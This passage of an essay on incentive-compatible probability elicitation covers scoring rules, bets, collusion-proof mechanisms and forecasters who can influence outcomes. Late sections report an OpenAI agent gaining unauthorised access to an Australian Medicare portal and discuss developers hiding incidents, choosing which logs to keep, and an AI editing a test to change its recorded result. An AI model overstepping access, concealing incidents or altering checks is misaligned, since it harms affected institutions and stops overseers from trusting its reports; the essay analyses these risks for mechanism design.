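These schemes still make assumptions about the reporter. Sandroni and Shmaya name two, probabilistic sophistication and dominance. Roughly, the reporter's beliefs must behave like probabilities, and the reporter must prefer a higher overall chance of the larger reward. Neither condition requires the reporter to maximize expected utility. Hossain and Okui prove that their rule also works under prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, provided that the reporter doesn't regard losing the lottery as a gain. The rule could fail for such people if losing brings a consolation prize, because they might see that prize as a gain.

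The binarized rule also requires the reporter to combine two sorts of uncertainty. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports it has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. They have to treat this as an 84% chance overall, as if all the uncertainty came from dice. Healy argues that Karni's mechanism can avoid this step if the elicitor presents it as a list. Each of 100 rows offers a choice between the ticket and a lottery, with a 1% chance of the prize in the first row, 2% in the second, and so on. The reporter says where they would switch from the ticket to the lottery, and one randomly chosen row counts. If they misstate the switching point, they get the option they like less on some rows and do no better on the others.

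The list therefore requires a weaker assumption, though it penalizes a given misreport only half as much as the binarized rule does. It also doesn't guarantee that the switching points are coherent. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might honestly switch at 40% for an event and at 40% for its opposite. The elicitor would then have learned about that person's preferences without obtaining a probability.

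### When the reporter already has a stake

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler described a different distortion in 1988. The event may make the reporter richer or poorer, quite apart from anything the elicitor pays. Suppose a firm has logarithmic utility and believes that an incident has a 10% chance. It is worth 100 (in millions of dollars, say) without an incident and 50 after one. Under logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so a dollar is worth twice as much to this firm after an incident. For a small ticket that pays $1, the firm is indifferent at the price q where

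0.10 × (1 − q)/50 = 0.90 × q/100,

which gives q = 2/11, or about 18%. With the same belief, a company that sells help with incidents, and would be worth 200 after one, would value the ticket at only about 5%.

Smaller payments don't help, since the 18% is already the price for a very small ticket. De Finetti justified using bets to measure belief by assuming stakes small enough for utility to be nearly linear. Kadane and Winkler found that the reporter's wealth, apart from the elicitor's payment, must also be independent of the event. A developer asked about its own incidents almost never meets that condition.

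Paying in lottery chances doesn't remove the distortion either. Winning a small prize is worth twice as much to the firm after an incident, so the firm raises its reported probability to win more often when one occurs. Under both the binarized rule and Karni's mechanism, its best report is again about 18%, and even with a prize of 50 it is about 16%. The lottery does remove the distortion that comes from the size of the payment. It also works if the firm's other wealth is uncertain for reasons unrelated to the incident, such as exchange rates.

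Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and cite a 1995 result by Karni and Zvi Safra. If the reporter has a hidden stake in the event, no scoring rule can elicit the probability unless the elicitor knows the reporter's utility function completely. An elicitor with full information can easily correct the report. A price of 2/11 corresponds to odds of 2 to 9. Since a dollar is worth twice as much to the firm after an incident, the elicitor halves the odds to 1 to 9 and recovers 10%. But a regulator is unlikely to know what a developer would be worth after an incident, let alone its owners' utility function. The regulator may do better to ask an outside evaluator with no stake in the company, even one that knows somewhat less about the system.

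This motive is separate from the developer's wish to publish a reassuring figure. The firm in the example reports 18% even though it gains nothing from the announcement. A developer with both motives may overstate or understate the probability, and the two effects would cancel only by luck.

### Experiments with people

Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink reported in 1999 that people paid in lottery chances departed further from risk-neutral behaviour than people paid in money. Hossain and Okui got a better result with their binarized rule. They told 153 students at Hokkaido University how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and asked for the probability that a randomly drawn ball would be a given colour. Each student had ten practice rounds, then one paid round under the binarized rule and one under the Brier payment in money. The root-mean-square error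 against the true probability was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the Brier payment. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to 50% under the Brier payment, as theory predicts, but not under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the results held in a near replication where each participant faced only one of the two rules.

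These experiments compare one rule with another. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, instead tested whether the binarized rule's incentives themselves encourage honesty. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a red urn would be selected with a stated chance, such as 2 in 10, and a blue urn otherwise. The students then reported the probability that the selected urn was red, so an honest answer only required repeating the number. The prize was $8, each student did ten rounds, and each version of the experiment had 59 or 60 participants. The researchers told all the students that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else the students learned about the payment.

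| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The winning chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same winning chances, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

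Showing students the winning chances nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The average false report in that version was about 17 percentage points off, too far to be a rounding error. When the stated chance was not 50%, 28.3% of these students' reports moved towards 50%, compared with 5.8% among students who were never shown the winning chances. In another version, students learned only after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

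A student told that there is an 80% chance the red urn was selected can report a number closer to 50% with little effect on the overall chance of winning. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance from 96% to 91% if the red urn was selected, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the blue urn was. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Several students explained afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn was selected. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict them, and in theory the lottery had already made those attitudes irrelevant.

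A different smooth proper scoring rule would not remove the temptation. Healy points out that, for someone who believes p, any such rule must balance small changes in the two payments in the ratio p to 1 − p. Someone who believes 80% and reports slightly less gains four times as much in the unlikely case as they lose in the likely one. Anyone who compares the two cases without weighting them correctly will find that attractive.

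The calculator, which worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report, eliminated the pull towards the middle but left many false reports. For stated chances other than 50%, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports to the task itself, 25% to failure to combine the two chances, and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. In a further test, they dropped the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose between pairs of winning chances, given a 20% or 30% chance that the first of the pair would count. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance. The problem therefore seems to lie in the incentives as people see them, and not just in how the researchers asked for a probability.

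The students who did best still had an $8 prize at stake and a promise that honesty would pay, so the experiment doesn't show that an elicitor should offer no payment. The effect was also smaller for harder questions. When students had to update their estimate after seeing balls drawn from the urn, 33% of those shown the winning chances were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25 to 28% in most other versions. Students' responses to an $8 lottery may also be a poor guide to how a company would respond to a million-dollar one. A company can hire someone to do the arithmetic, though its managers may still prefer a similar chance of winning whatever the outcome.

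A bias towards the middle can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition in which participants solved addition problems and then gave the probability that they had ranked first in a group of four. Without numerical information about the payment, men gave themselves a chance 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did. With the information, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who gave every participant the information would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

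Karni's mechanism and random prices both ask for simpler comparisons, but the evidence that they do better is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Charles Holt and Angela Smith found a list of lottery choices more accurate than its rivals. Hao and Houser (2011) compared a version of Karni's mechanism in which participants state a number with one in which they watch the lottery's winning chance rise and stop it when they would rather have the lottery than the ticket. The second version was more accurate when enough participants were naive about the incentives. However, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing the incentives of a random-price mechanism also increased false reports. Sun blames misunderstanding, since participants spent about the same time on the tasks whether or not they saw the incentives. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral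 Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

Hiding the numbers is an awkward remedy because the reporter must trust the elicitor that honest reporting is in its interest, and a company's lawyers would ask to see the formula. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for a less precise answer so that the incentive can be simpler and stronger. For example, a regulator that will require extra safeguards above a 5% probability could offer the developer one choice, between a ticket that pays a prize if the incident occurs and a lottery with a 5% chance of the same prize. A developer that believes the probability is 10% would halve its chance of winning by choosing the lottery. That loss is much easier to see than the fraction of a percentage point at stake under Karni's mechanism. But an outside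 stake in the incident can still mislead the regulator. A firm with logarithmic utility that would lose half its worth in an incident values a small ticket as much as a lottery with an almost 6% chance of the same prize, even when it believes the probability of an incident is only 3%. It would therefore choose the ticket and appear to be above the threshold.

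## Bets between two parties who dispute a claim

So far the elicitor has supplied the money. Two people who disagree can pay each other instead, if they can agree on a price. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model will cause a serious incident this year, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. Alice would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the incident happens at any price between 40 and 70 cents, and Bob would sell it to her. The obvious compromise is 55 cents, where each expects to gain 15 cents.

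But splitting the difference rewards lying. If Alice claims to believe 50%, the midpoint drops to 45 cents and her expected gain rises to 25 cents. Bob can also raise his expected gain by claiming 60%. If they both lie, Bob appears to think an incident is more likely than Alice does, so he buys the ticket from her for 55 cents, and each of them expects to lose 15 cents.

### Even Odds

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a method called Even Odds, in which the bettors' probabilities determine both the size and the price of the bet. The bettors first agree on a scale, such as $100, and each writes down a probability. Once they know the outcome, each pays the other the scale multiplied by their own Brier score. Suppose Alice gives an incident a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.4. If the incident happens, Alice's Brier score is 0.09 and Bob's is 0.36, so she pays $9, he pays $36,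 and she gains $27. If it does not, she pays $49, he pays $16, and she loses $33. In effect, Alice has staked $33 and Bob $27. Alice expects to gain 0.7 × $27 − 0.3 × $33 = $9, and Bob expects to gain 0.6 × $33 − 0.4 × $27, which is also $9.

To see why honesty is optimal, let a be Alice's belief, r her report, b Bob's report and D the scale. Someone who believes a expects a report of x to have a Brier score of a(1 − a) + (x − a)². Alice receives Bob's score and pays her own, so the a(1 − a) cancels and her expected gain is

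D[(b − a)² − (r − a)²].

Her report appears only in the second term, which is zero when r = a and otherwise reduces her gain. This is true whatever Bob reports, and the same argument applies to him. If both are honest, each expects to gain D(a − b)². Garrabrant derived the formula by requiring both honesty and equal expected gains.

The price is still the midpoint, since Alice puts up 55% of the $60 pot. If she claims 50%, she gets the better price of 45 cents, but the pot shrinks to $20 and her expected gain falls to $5. However, small disagreements produce tiny bets. With a $100 scale, bettors who believe 10% and 2% expect to gain only 64 cents each. They could pay each other logarithmic scores instead. Honesty would still be optimal and their expected gains would rise to $8.43 and $5.13, but the gains would no longer be equal.

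The proof assumes that Alice is risk-neutral. If she is risk-averse, she will move her report towards Bob's to make the bet smaller. She doesn't need to assume that Bob is ignorant, because her report affects only her own score. But if she suspects that he has seen test results she hasn't, she may expect to lose even if she reports honestly, and so decline to bet.

A bettor can still cheat if the scale can be renegotiated. Suppose Alice claims 50%, sees that the resulting stakes are small, and then suggests tripling them to make the bet worthwhile. She now stakes $27 against Bob's $33 and expects to gain $15. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* describes this trick and recommends fixing the scale before anyone mentions a probability. The trick works because people judge a bet by its odds and forget its size. The post reports a poll that asked 34 people to choose between two bets,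 giving the odds but not the amounts. Only five answered that they could not choose without more information.

A similar method splits the wager into 99 small bets. Each is a ticket that pays $2 if the claim is true, with prices running from 1% to 99% of the payout. Alice buys from Bob every ticket priced between his report of 40% and hers of 70%, at an average of 55%. If she claims 50% instead, she misses the tickets priced from 51% to 69%, which she considers underpriced, and pays the same as before for the rest. The total pot is within about $2 of the Even Odds pot with a $100 scale, and with finer price steps the two methods become identical, since the Brier rule gives equal weight to every price. The 99 bets make it easier to see why a bettor gains nothing by lying, but they can't distinguish a belief of 70.2% from one of 70.8%. Here too the bettors have to fix the maximum wager in advance.

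### Larger groups

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to any number of people. Each person reports a probability and wagers a sum of their choice. Their net winnings are their wager multiplied by the difference between their own Brier payment and the group's wager-weighted average. Two people who wager $200 each are therefore playing Even Odds with a scale of $100.

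Money moves only between bettors, so the organiser needs no budget. Nobody can lose more than they wagered or gain by splitting a wager among false identities. Lambert and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only mechanism that has these features, treats everyone alike, rewards accuracy and works the same way in any currency.

These bets encourage honest reporting on the assumption that bettors do not change their minds when they see what others do. If bettors learn from one another, the size of the total wager may be a clue to the outcome, which gives them a slight incentive to misreport. This incentive disappears as each bettor's share of the money becomes small.

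The mechanism also makes it possible to profit without risk. Suppose a third bettor, Carol, thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, and all three wager $100 each. The middle columns of the table show what each wins or loses.

| | Report | Lambert and colleagues: incident | Lambert and colleagues: no incident | With the repair: incident | With the repair: no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
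| Alice | 70% | +$33 | −$27 | +$31.50 | −$28.50 |
| Bob | 40% | +$6 | +$6 | $0 | $0 |
| Carol | 10% | −$39 | +$21 | −$40.50 | +$19.50 |
| Organiser | | $0 | $0 | +$9 | +$9 |

Bob makes $6 whatever happens, because his report is the average of the other two. Anyone who knew the others' reports could do the same without knowing anything about the model. Chen, Devanur and colleagues show in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a guaranteed profit is available whenever the other bettors disagree. This pays people for something other than information. It doesn't make honesty a worse policy on average, though, and bettors who report simultaneously can't easily work out which report guarantees the profit.

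Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by comparing each bettor's score with the score that the average of the others' reports would have earned, instead of with the average of the others' scores. Bob's report equals that average report, so he gets nothing, and the organiser keeps the $9 he would have gained from the others' disagreement. The drawback is that a bettor can now expect to earn more when a rival's report improves, which is unnatural in a competition.

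The bettors can also be language models. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) wanted to combine several models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever model knows most about the question. Under the mechanism of Lambert and colleagues, a model that expects to beat the average should wager as much as it can, and any other model should wager nothing, so the size of a wager reflects little of how much the model knows. Luo and colleagues add a penalty of c times the square of the wager. A model that expects to score A points above a baseline set by the others' reports then does best by wagering A/(2c), so a model with twice the expected advantage wagers twice as much. Since a model's own report doesn't affect its baseline, it still does best by predicting honestly, even if it learns from the others.

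In tests on question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, a small network learned to set each model's wager from that model's internal activations. The combined predictions were about as accurate as those from methods that train the weights centrally. This is good evidence that such wagers can identify the better-informed model. A theorem about the payments shows that models trying to win would predict honestly, but the accuracy figures do not test this.

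### Collusion

An elicitor who pays several forecasters separately has a worse problem, because the forecasters can profit by coordinating their reports. Under the ordinary Brier payment with a maximum of $1, Alice, Bob and Carol together collect $1.74 if the incident happens and $2.34 if it does not. If they meet beforehand and all report their average, 40%, they collect $1.92 or $2.52. That is 18 cents more either way, which they can split so that each of them gains. Chun and Shachter, in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012), show that every strictly proper scoring rule allows this whenever the forecasters disagree.

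The forecasters don't have to know one another. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that an intermediary could collect their beliefs, submit the average for everyone and keep the difference. The elicitor would then see a false consensus and could not tell who had been accurate. It also could not easily infer the true beliefs from the shared report. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters who believe 40%, 50% and 90% can profit from any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7%.

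Even Odds is immune to collusion because whatever one bettor gains, the other loses. Larger groups are harder to protect, since some members can collude at the expense of the rest. Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper scheme that prevents collusion if no report is too close to 0% or 100%. But with five forecasters limited to reports between 10% and 90%, it could require payments of more than ten trillion dollars. The elicitor could scale the payments down, but then forecasters whose reports average about 50% would earn almost the same whatever they said. Their more practical scheme pays a fixed sum for being on the right side of 50%, plus the Brier payment for the group's median report. Forecasters never benefit from lying under this scheme, but often they lose nothing by it.

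Neyman and Roughgarden found a complete solution, which Chun and Shachter had doubted existed. Each of m forecasters receives their own Brier payment minus (m − 1)² times the payment that the others' average report would have earned, plus a small adjustment. A coalition's total then depends only on the sum of its members' reports, and any change to that sum lowers the total under at least one outcome. With ten forecasters, however, the multiplier is 81, so most of what a forecaster wins or loses depends on other people. Colluders may also be able to raise the total they all *expect* to receive, even if they can't guarantee a gain. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper rule prevents that.

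Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to answer the question by pairing forecasters at random and paying each the difference between their own Brier payment and their partner's. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the proof treats each forecaster's pay separately and colluders can share their winnings. Suppose Alice and Carol are two of four forecasters and agree to report 40% each. If they are paired with each other, their total is zero, whatever they report. If they are paired with the two outsiders, which happens two times in three, they make 18 cents more between them than they would have without colluding, whether or not there is an incident.

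### One prize for the best forecaster

Most forecasting contests pay only the top few entrants, which rewards extreme reports even when the organiser ranks entrants by a strictly proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why, using the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and knows that the only rival will report 90%. An honest report of 80% wins only if the event does not happen, which the forecaster considers 20% likely. A report of 95% wins if the event happens, which the forecaster considers 80% likely.

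Entrants do exploit this. Andrew Landgraf, who won the machine-learning site Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize. Developers of AI forecasters face the same temptation on a leaderboard if they care mainly about coming first.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly optimal only if it chooses the winner partly at random. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning starts equal, then rises or falls with the gap between their score and the average of the others. In the example above, using Brier payments, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. With only one event, the winner is therefore close to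 random, and honesty raises the forecaster's chance only slightly. If there are many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of getting the prize approaches 100%.

### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who makes an ordinary bet that AI will kill everyone by 2030 cannot collect if they win. The economist Bryan Caplan gets round this by having the optimist pay first. He made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of human extinction from AI. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan has paid Colburn $250, and if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation.

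If humanity survives, Colburn will have borrowed $250 for a little under four years at a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Suppose he discounts the future at 10% a year, so that $250 now is worth as much to him as a guaranteed $356 in 2030. If he thinks the chance of doom is d, his expected repayment is (1 − d) × $500, which is less than $356 only if d is more than about 29%.

For anyone who can borrow from a bank at 10%, the bank loan is better than the bet however likely doom is, because the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. If humanity survives, the borrower owes the bank $356 or Caplan $500, and if it doesn't, they owe nothing in either case. The threshold for taking the bet is a 29% probability of doom only if 10% is the pessimist's own discount rate and they have no cheaper way to borrow. If Colburn's discount rate is 21% or more, he gains from the bet without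 believing in doom. By Caplan's account, the 2017 bet doubles his money in twelve years, which is only about 6% a year, so Yudkowsky's acceptance implies even less about his belief in doom.

Caplan's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret, because whether it beats his other investments depends on Colburn's credit and not on AI. Those investments would also be worthless after the end of the world. If they earn 5% above inflation, his $250 would grow to about $300 by 2030, so he does better with the bet as long as Colburn, if he survives, is at least 60% likely to repay.

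Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. That may be a better test than his bet, since how much someone wants to borrow does depend on how likely they think they are to have to repay it. But a person who puts doom at 40% still thinks they will probably have to repay, and may have little use for extra spending in the meantime.

### Public bets about AI and the economy

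Bets on growth or jobs avoid this problem, because the winner will be around to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. At face value, the 4:1 odds imply that MacAskill's side think the chance of this is at least 20% and that Moll and Ho think it is at most 20%.

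But a dollar may be worth less to people after explosive growth has made them rich. If it is worth half as much, MacAskill's side expect to gain only if they put the chance above one third, and Moll and Ho expect to gain if they put it anywhere below that. The bet is then stronger evidence of MacAskill's optimism about growth than it looks, and weaker evidence of Moll's scepticism. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk, which might find money more or less useful in such a world. Nobody has put the stakes in escrow. If MacAskill's side thought there was a 10% chance that the losers would fail to pay, this alone would raise their threshold from 20% to about 22%.

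The bettors still had to word the bet carefully. They excluded rebounds from recessions by measuring growth from the previous peak, specified that only humans count in "per capita", and agreed to wait for a later official estimate if the first came within half a percentage point of 15%. Other bettors have accepted terms that only roughly match their disagreement. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as two of three things: OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion. AI share prices could halve without meeting any of these conditions. By taking the bet, Remmelt therefore shows some belief that revenue will collapse, which is a stronger claim than that investors will lose a lot of money.

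The form of payment also affects what probability a bet implies. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet on whether US unemployment will average more than 8% in 2027. Vasco Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if it does, and Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice if it does not. If the loser saw no value in the donation, Manheim's acceptance would imply that he gave unemployment above 8% a probability of at least one third. Someone who saw some value in the other side's cause would accept at a lower probability.

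In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, that the US economy would still be roughly normal on 14 February 2029. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that pundits make extraordinary predictions without evidence. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he says he chose economic indicators because they are measurable, whereas terms such as AGI let people change the criteria later.

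To win, deBoer needed all seventeen conditions to hold. *zeshen's Shortform* lists several: unemployment no higher than 18%, real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no official occupational category losing half its jobs. Traders on the play-money prediction site Manifold gave him a 61% chance in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* Another Manifold page, *Will the US economy still be normal*, priced the conditions separately and put the occupation condition at a 71% chance of holding. Each limit is generous, but deBoer could be right that the economy will stay normal and still lose because one occupational category lost half its jobs.

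The two do not seem to have bet on these terms, since Manifold's question presents the bet as hypothetical. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a machine-made summary, reports that Alexander balked. The summary is weak evidence, because it also puts unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis at 15%, when the peak was about 10%. Even if Alexander refused, he could still have expected AI to transform the economy after 2029, or to raise output without first causing mass unemployment. A commenter on Kling's blog noted another reason to refuse. If Alexander owns shares, an AI boom would already pay him well, so he would want better odds on a bet that pays in the same boom.

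Publicity also affects who offers a bet and who accepts it. DeBoer wrote that he hoped to "get a little juice" from the offer, which he could do even if Alexander declined. Alexander would have had to negotiate seventeen conditions and then risk losing publicly over any one of them. Even Odds would have spared them the argument over the price and given each a reason to state an honest probability, but they would still have had to agree on what counts as a normal economy.

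## When the reporter can change the event or how it is recorded

Neither deBoer nor Alexander could have changed the US economy to win a bet, but a developer that forecasts incidents involving its own model can cause or prevent them. It can also influence whether anyone records them, and its forecast may itself make them more or less likely. The proofs so far rest on the assumption that none of this happens. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event, in a passage quoted by *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

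### Causing or preventing the event

A reporter who honestly reports a belief of p expects a Brier payment of 1 − p(1 − p) times the stake. This is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%, so the reporter does best when the outcome is certain, whichever outcome it is. A developer that believes an incident has a 10% chance expects 0.91 of the stake. If it can rule out an incident, it can report 0% and collect the whole stake. It can also collect the whole stake by staging an incident and reporting 100%. Either plan makes the forecast perfectly accurate and raises the expected payment by 0.09 of the stake, which is $90,000 on a $1 million stake.

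To profit by causing an incident, the developer has to plan it before it reports. Once it has reported 10%, an incident would pay 0.19 and a year without one would pay 0.99, so it has a reason to prevent incidents and none to cause them. Under any smooth proper rule, the difference between the two payments is the slope of the curve G at the report. For the Brier rule the slope is 2r − 1, so anyone who reports less than 50% earns more if the event doesn't happen. Random prices can be more dangerous, because a developer that buys tickets this way always earns more if an incident happens. If it honestly reports 10%, its expected gain is half a cent per $1 ticket. If it reports 100% and then causes the incident, its expected gain is 50 cents.

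The elicitor can stop rewarding harm without giving up honesty. Suppose it fines the developer the whole stake, counted as 1, if an incident happens. The expected payment for a report of r is then

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² − p = (1 − p)² − (r − p)².

The fine doesn't depend on the report, so the developer's best report is still p, its probability of an incident. But an honest developer's expected payoff is now (1 − p)², which falls as an incident becomes more likely. It is 0.81 if the developer thinks an incident has a 10% chance, 1 if the developer makes an incident impossible, and 0 if it makes one certain.

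A fine below 1 would often be enough, because a developer with belief p gains nothing by making the incident certain as long as the fine is at least p. A fine of 0.10, for example, deters a developer that believes the probability is 10%. But the elicitor doesn't know p, and a fine of 1 works for every belief. If a developer would lose more than the stake in lawsuits and sales after an incident, the elicitor doesn't need to add a fine. With random prices, the elicitor can get the same effect as a fine by having the developer sell tickets instead of buying them. An honest developer's expected gain is then (1 − p)²/2, half of what it expects under the Brier payment with a fine of 1.

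Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study mechanisms that give forecasters no reason to act against the interests of the elicitor, who runs the mechanism. They warn that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release could encourage sabotage. They characterize all the proper scoring rules that avoid this problem. For a harmful yes-or-no event, the curve G must never slope upwards. They also find that with n forecasters, the elicitor may have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this protection. This may be because volunteers will not sign up to be fined for an incident, so the elicitor has to offer a bonus for a year without one. If any of the forecasters could cause an incident, all of them need the bonus.

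A similar adjustment works when the reporter forecasts a quantity. Suppose a programmer predicts that a task will take 10 days, and the company deducts the squared error from a bonus. A programmer who finishes in 7 days gets a larger bonus by sitting idle until day 10. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adds a term that depends only on the actual completion time and is large enough that finishing earlier always scores higher. For tasks of at most 20 days, the score could be 2xy − y² − 40x, where y is the prediction and x is the actual time. The best prediction is still the expected time, but a programmer who predicted 10 days now gains 60 points by finishing on day 7 instead of day 10. If the company scores the programmer's manager the same way, the two also gain nothing by agreeing on a padded prediction and slowing the work to match it.

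Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can pretend a finished task is unfinished, but can't pass off an unfinished task as finished. This assumption is convenient because the only lie it allows is one that their rule makes unprofitable. But a developer that has had an incident profits by claiming that nothing happened, and this may be easy to do.

### Concealing the event

The fine rewards a developer as much for hiding incidents as for preventing them, because the payment depends on whether the elicitor records an incident. A developer that is sure it could keep any incident secret will report zero and collect the full stake. A developer that believes the chance of an incident is 10%, but could hide half of its incidents, would report 5%, which is an honest forecast of whether the elicitor will record an incident.

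The temptation is greatest after an incident has happened. Suppose the developer has reported 10%. Under the plain Brier payment, it receives 0.19 if the elicitor learns of the incident and 0.99 if not. With the fine, it loses 0.81 if the elicitor learns of the incident and still receives 0.99 if not. On a $1 million stake, the fine raises the reward for concealment from $800,000 to $1.8 million. Suppose a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, in which case the developer loses the $1.8 million. The elicitor would have to add a penalty of more than $7.2 million for concealment to make disclosure the better choice.

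A developer can know about an incident before anyone else does, as happened in 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. A Russian news item, The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, dates the access to 18 June and says OpenAI discovered it in August while checking its models' behaviour. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

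Suppose OpenAI had sold a ticket that paid out if one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a government system by the end of August, with the result settled on 1 September from public reports. The buyer would have received nothing, even though the access had happened more than ten weeks earlier and, according to The Geek, OpenAI already knew about it. Nobody was paying OpenAI for a forecast, and the delay before the breach became public doesn't show that OpenAI hid it for gain.

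Even after disclosure, the two sides could have disagreed about whether the breach counted. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The breach would count if the ticket covered any unauthorised access, but if the ticket covered only "serious" incidents, OpenAI could argue that this one was not serious.

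The usual safeguard is independent resolution, in which someone with no stake in the forecast uses a definition fixed in advance to decide whether the event happened. Independence would not have been enough in the Medicare case, because the Australian government had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI but didn't learn of the access for twelve weeks. An independent resolver also needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as logs that go directly to a third party. The ticket should settle late enough for hidden incidents to be discovered, and the elicitor should be able to recover a payment if an incident is discovered after that. Anyone who has bought tickets from the developer may also help, because they have a financial reason to look for incidents that it failed to disclose, though they also have a reason to fake or cause one.

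The resolver doesn't have to catch every incident. If it catches 90% of incidents whatever the developer does, a developer that believes an incident has a 10% chance of happening will report 9%, and the elicitor can correct for this. The correction fails if the developer can lower the catch rate, for example by deciding which logs to keep. Similarly, an AI system that forecasts whether its own code will pass a test can change the recorded result if it can edit the test.

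### Forecasts that change the event

Now suppose that the developer can neither cause nor hide an incident, but attackers read its forecasts. A high forecast suggests to them that the model is vulnerable, so more of them attack. Say that after a report of r, the chance of an incident is 0.1 + 0.6r. Only a report of 25% is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the chance of an incident once attackers have read it. But the developer can expect a higher Brier payment if it reports a lower figure.

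| Report | Chance of an incident after the report | Expected Brier payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.86 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.70 |

The developer does best by reporting zero, although it knows that this leaves a 10% chance of an incident. It accepts some inaccuracy because a low report makes the outcome easier to predict. Even slightly understating the risk raises its expected payoff. If it reports 24% instead of 25%, the chance of an incident falls to 24.4%. The inaccuracy costs it less than 0.00002 of the stake, but it gains about 0.003 of the stake because the outcome is more predictable.

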